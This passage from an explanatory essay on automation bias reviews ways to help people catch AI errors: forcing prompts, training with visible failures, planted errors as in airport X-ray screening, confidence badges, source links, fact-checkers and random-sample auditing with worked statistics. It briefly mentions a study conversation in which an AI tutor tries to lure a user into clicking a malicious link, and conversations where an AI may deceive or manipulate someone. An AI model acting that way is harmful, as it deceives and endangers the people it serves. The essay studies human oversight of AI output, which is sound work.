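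Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps on longer work. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving written feedback, each person did one of the following:

| Condition | What people did | Number of people |
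|---|---|---|
| No prompt | Clicked "Proceed" | 60 |
| Assumptions | Picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed | 45 |
| What if | Picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed | 50 |
| Both | Answered the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt | 59 |

People accepted flawed work least often with the assumptions prompt and most often with the what-if prompt. The difference between the two was statistically significant but small, and neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt. People rated the two prompts together as the most helpful, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

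Another analysis in the same paper, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. In it, the assumptions group judged the AI's work correctly only 33% of the time, compared with 52% for people with no prompt. It also reverses the finding that people judged error-free work more accurately than flawed work. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had swapped right and wrong judgements. In that case, the assumptions prompt would look better than no prompt. As published, the results show only that one prompt worked better than another.

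The prompts did not significantly increase the overall mental effort of the tasks or make people reject more of the error-free drafts. One person interviewed in a companion study complained that the what-if prompt "interrupted my thought process". Each session lasted about an hour, so this experiment also can't show whether the effects last.

### Letting people see the machine fail

Seeing a diagnostic aid fail seems to keep people checking better than a warning does. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey with the simulated spacecraft, in which 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had seen the aid fail in training verified its diagnoses more fully than those who had never seen it fail.

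Bahner and colleagues instead trained students with missed alarms. To make sure that nobody overlooked the lesson, they had the students record every fault, and an experimenter gave them feedback after each of three 20-minute units. In the test that followed, trained students did far better than untrained students at the first missed alarm. At the second, 18% of the trained students overlooked the fault, compared with 22% of the untrained students, who by then had encountered a real failure. The training therefore helped about as much as one real failure. That benefit is much larger when the first failure would be an invented case in a court filing than when it would be a wrong film recommendation.

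The effect lasted for the two hours of the experiment with 88 students described earlier. Checking did not decline as the aid kept being right, although Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had expected it to. They had reasoned that each skipped check that does no harm encourages people to skip another. The students who had seen an early failure did not take significantly longer over each diagnosis, so their extra checking added little time.

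Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

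A company could train its staff on a set of chatbot answers with known errors. The Berlin students learned about each of the aid's functions separately, so the set should include invented citations, summaries that contradict their source, and reviews that omit something important. The company would also need to update the set when a new model made different kinds of errors.

### Planting known errors

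Airports go further and plant fake threats during ordinary work. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, most airports worldwide use software that occasionally adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught it. The planted threats make targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect, and managers can see how many of them each screener misses.

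Airports have mainly used the system for training and monitoring. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planted targets with feedback also helped people find rare targets in laboratory searches.

Planted threats can look fake. A bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 83 professional screeners search 600 images with planted threats and found that threats at odd angles, which appeared in about one image in six, were easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would miss only slightly more planted threats, 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The flaw was much more common among loose items in a tray than in bags, so airports could reduce it by choosing where to plant threats.

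For chatbot answers, the best planted errors would probably be real hallucinations that someone had already caught. The ideal reader described earlier missed about 90 of the 100 false claims among 10,000 and wrongly doubted 5 true ones. If her employer plants another 420 false claims, 5% of what she reads is false. She becomes more suspicious, so she misses only about 68 of the original errors but wrongly doubts about 67 true claims. Real readers adjust less than the ideal one, so both changes would probably be smaller.

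The employer also has to write the planted errors and remove all of them before anyone uses the text. Immediate feedback may prevent the loss of trust that Bainbridge expected from artificial failures, because it shows readers which errors their employer planted and which the model made.

### Pointing to the doubtful answers

A reader with limited time would do better to check the answers most likely to be wrong. Models can help by stating their confidence, hedging, highlighting doubtful passages or abstaining. All of these signals also imply that everything else is safer.

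Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a user checks 300 at random. If every check works, she finds about 15 errors and misses 35. A new display then marks 100 answers as doubtful, and she checks only those. If they include 30 of the errors, she misses 20 while checking a third as many answers. But if they include only 10, she misses 40, more than before, even though the display picks out errors twice as well as chance. Such a display reduces missed errors only if the share of errors it marks is larger than the share of answers she used to check.

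Buçinca and colleagues tested such a signal. One version of their system showed the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was uncertain, along with its explanation. People did no better with this version than with the explanation alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* describes a more elaborate signal. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divided each question into about nine parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. The interface put a green badge on answers rated at least 80%, which people could leave unchanged. It marked the rest in orange and required people to answer those parts themselves.

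On some graduate-level science questions, the model rated every part at 90% or higher, so people did not have to check anything, but the final answer was wrong. Of 12 such questions, a majority of people working alone got 6 right, while the process with badges got 1 right. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a check that covers only doubtful parts can miss confident errors.

Good calibration alone would not solve this. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the errors. For that, the model has to be less confident when it is wrong. The researchers compared pairs of right and wrong answers from GPT-5-mini. On 191 questions from across the study, the right answer had the higher confidence in about 81% of pairs. On conversations in which an AI might have been deceiving or manipulating someone,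 the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

The researchers suggest showing people a whole conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted to preserve the context, but they have not tested this. Highlighting would have the same weakness as the badges if people skimmed everything else.

When a model abstains, the user can't accept a wrong answer, as she still could after a warning. But she also loses some answers that would have been right, as the SimpleQA results showed. She may check the answers she does receive less often because the model was surer of them.

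### Making each check easier

A link to the right passage in a source can make checking worthwhile at a much lower error rate. In the earlier example, a 3-minute check was worthwhile if more than 3.3% of outputs were wrong. If a link cuts the time to 1 minute, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 1.1%. Readers lose this benefit if they only confirm that the link opens.

An automated fact-checker can save more time, but as models improve, a larger share of its warnings are false alarms. Suppose it flags 80% of false claims and 5% of true ones. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false, it flags 8 of them and about 50 true ones, so about six in seven warnings are false alarms. The tool is still useful, because looking into all 58 would take about three hours, compared with 50 hours to check every claim. But people may start to ignore the warnings if most are false. If the fact-checker is a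 language model, it may also share the first model's errors.

The complementarity study tested whether people judge hard questions better when they see a model's reasoning. One group saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Another group used the version that split questions into parts. The table shows how often people answered correctly on 122 questions where the model had low confidence.

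| | People alone | With the model's top two answers | With the question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the first answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant and could have come partly from cases where the second answer was right. Overall, people with this help were right 38.3% of the time, almost the same as the model alone (37.7%). The help mostly led people to accept good answers and did little to make them catch bad ones, but the difference between the two gains is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

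Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to verify, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion to avoid work they could have done correctly themselves.

Splitting questions into parts did not significantly change accuracy in either row. The paper's main text says people answered the parts without seeing the model's answers, but its description of the interface says the answers were on the screen, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people judge each part independently. The closest test is the version of the meal task in which people chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion. That version did not do significantly better than the other forcing steps, and it required people to do the whole task themselves first.

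Splitting a question can also remove the part that matters. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while discussing gardening. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

### Checking a random sample

A firm can rely less on each person's alertness by having someone thoroughly check a random sample of outputs. It can then use the results to judge how much checking the rest need.

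The rule for how many clean checks a user needs before she can safely stop also works for a firm. If a firm checks n random outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, because the chance that all n are correct, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when the error rate p is about 3/n. For 300 clean checks, the limit is about 1%. If one of the 300 is wrong, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

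At 3 minutes each, 300 checks take 15 hours. A firm that produces 10,000 outputs a month can easily spare that time, since checking them all would take 500 hours. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day and checks a random tenth of the answers would need 300 days to complete 300 checks.

The rule assumes that every check finds the error if there is one. If checks catch only half of the errors, 300 clean checks show only that the error rate is below about 2%. The firm can estimate the share of errors that checks catch by planting known errors in the sample. If the checker finds 40 of 50, that share is about 80% and the upper limit on the error rate is 1.25%, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

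When errors cluster, 300 claims may not be 300 independent checks. Suppose the claims come from ten documents with 30 claims each, and errors occur only in occasional bad documents. If all ten are clean, the firm can conclude only that fewer than about 26% of documents are bad. It would learn more by checking one claim from each of 300 documents.

Second, a low average can hide a subject on which the model is often wrong. If 2% of a firm's questions concern obscure precedents, and the model gets 40% of those wrong but makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is only 0.8%. A random sample of 300 answers would include about six on those precedents and would have a 9% chance of containing no errors. The firm's average would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the lawyer who handles those precedents. A separate sample of 60 answers about them would almost certainly reveal the problem.

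Sampling also misses most errors. At an error rate of 1%, 10,000 outputs contain about 100 errors, and a sample of 300 finds about three. Checking the remaining 9,700 outputs to find the other 97 would take another 485 hours, so it is worthwhile only if the firm would lose more than five hours to each uncaught error.
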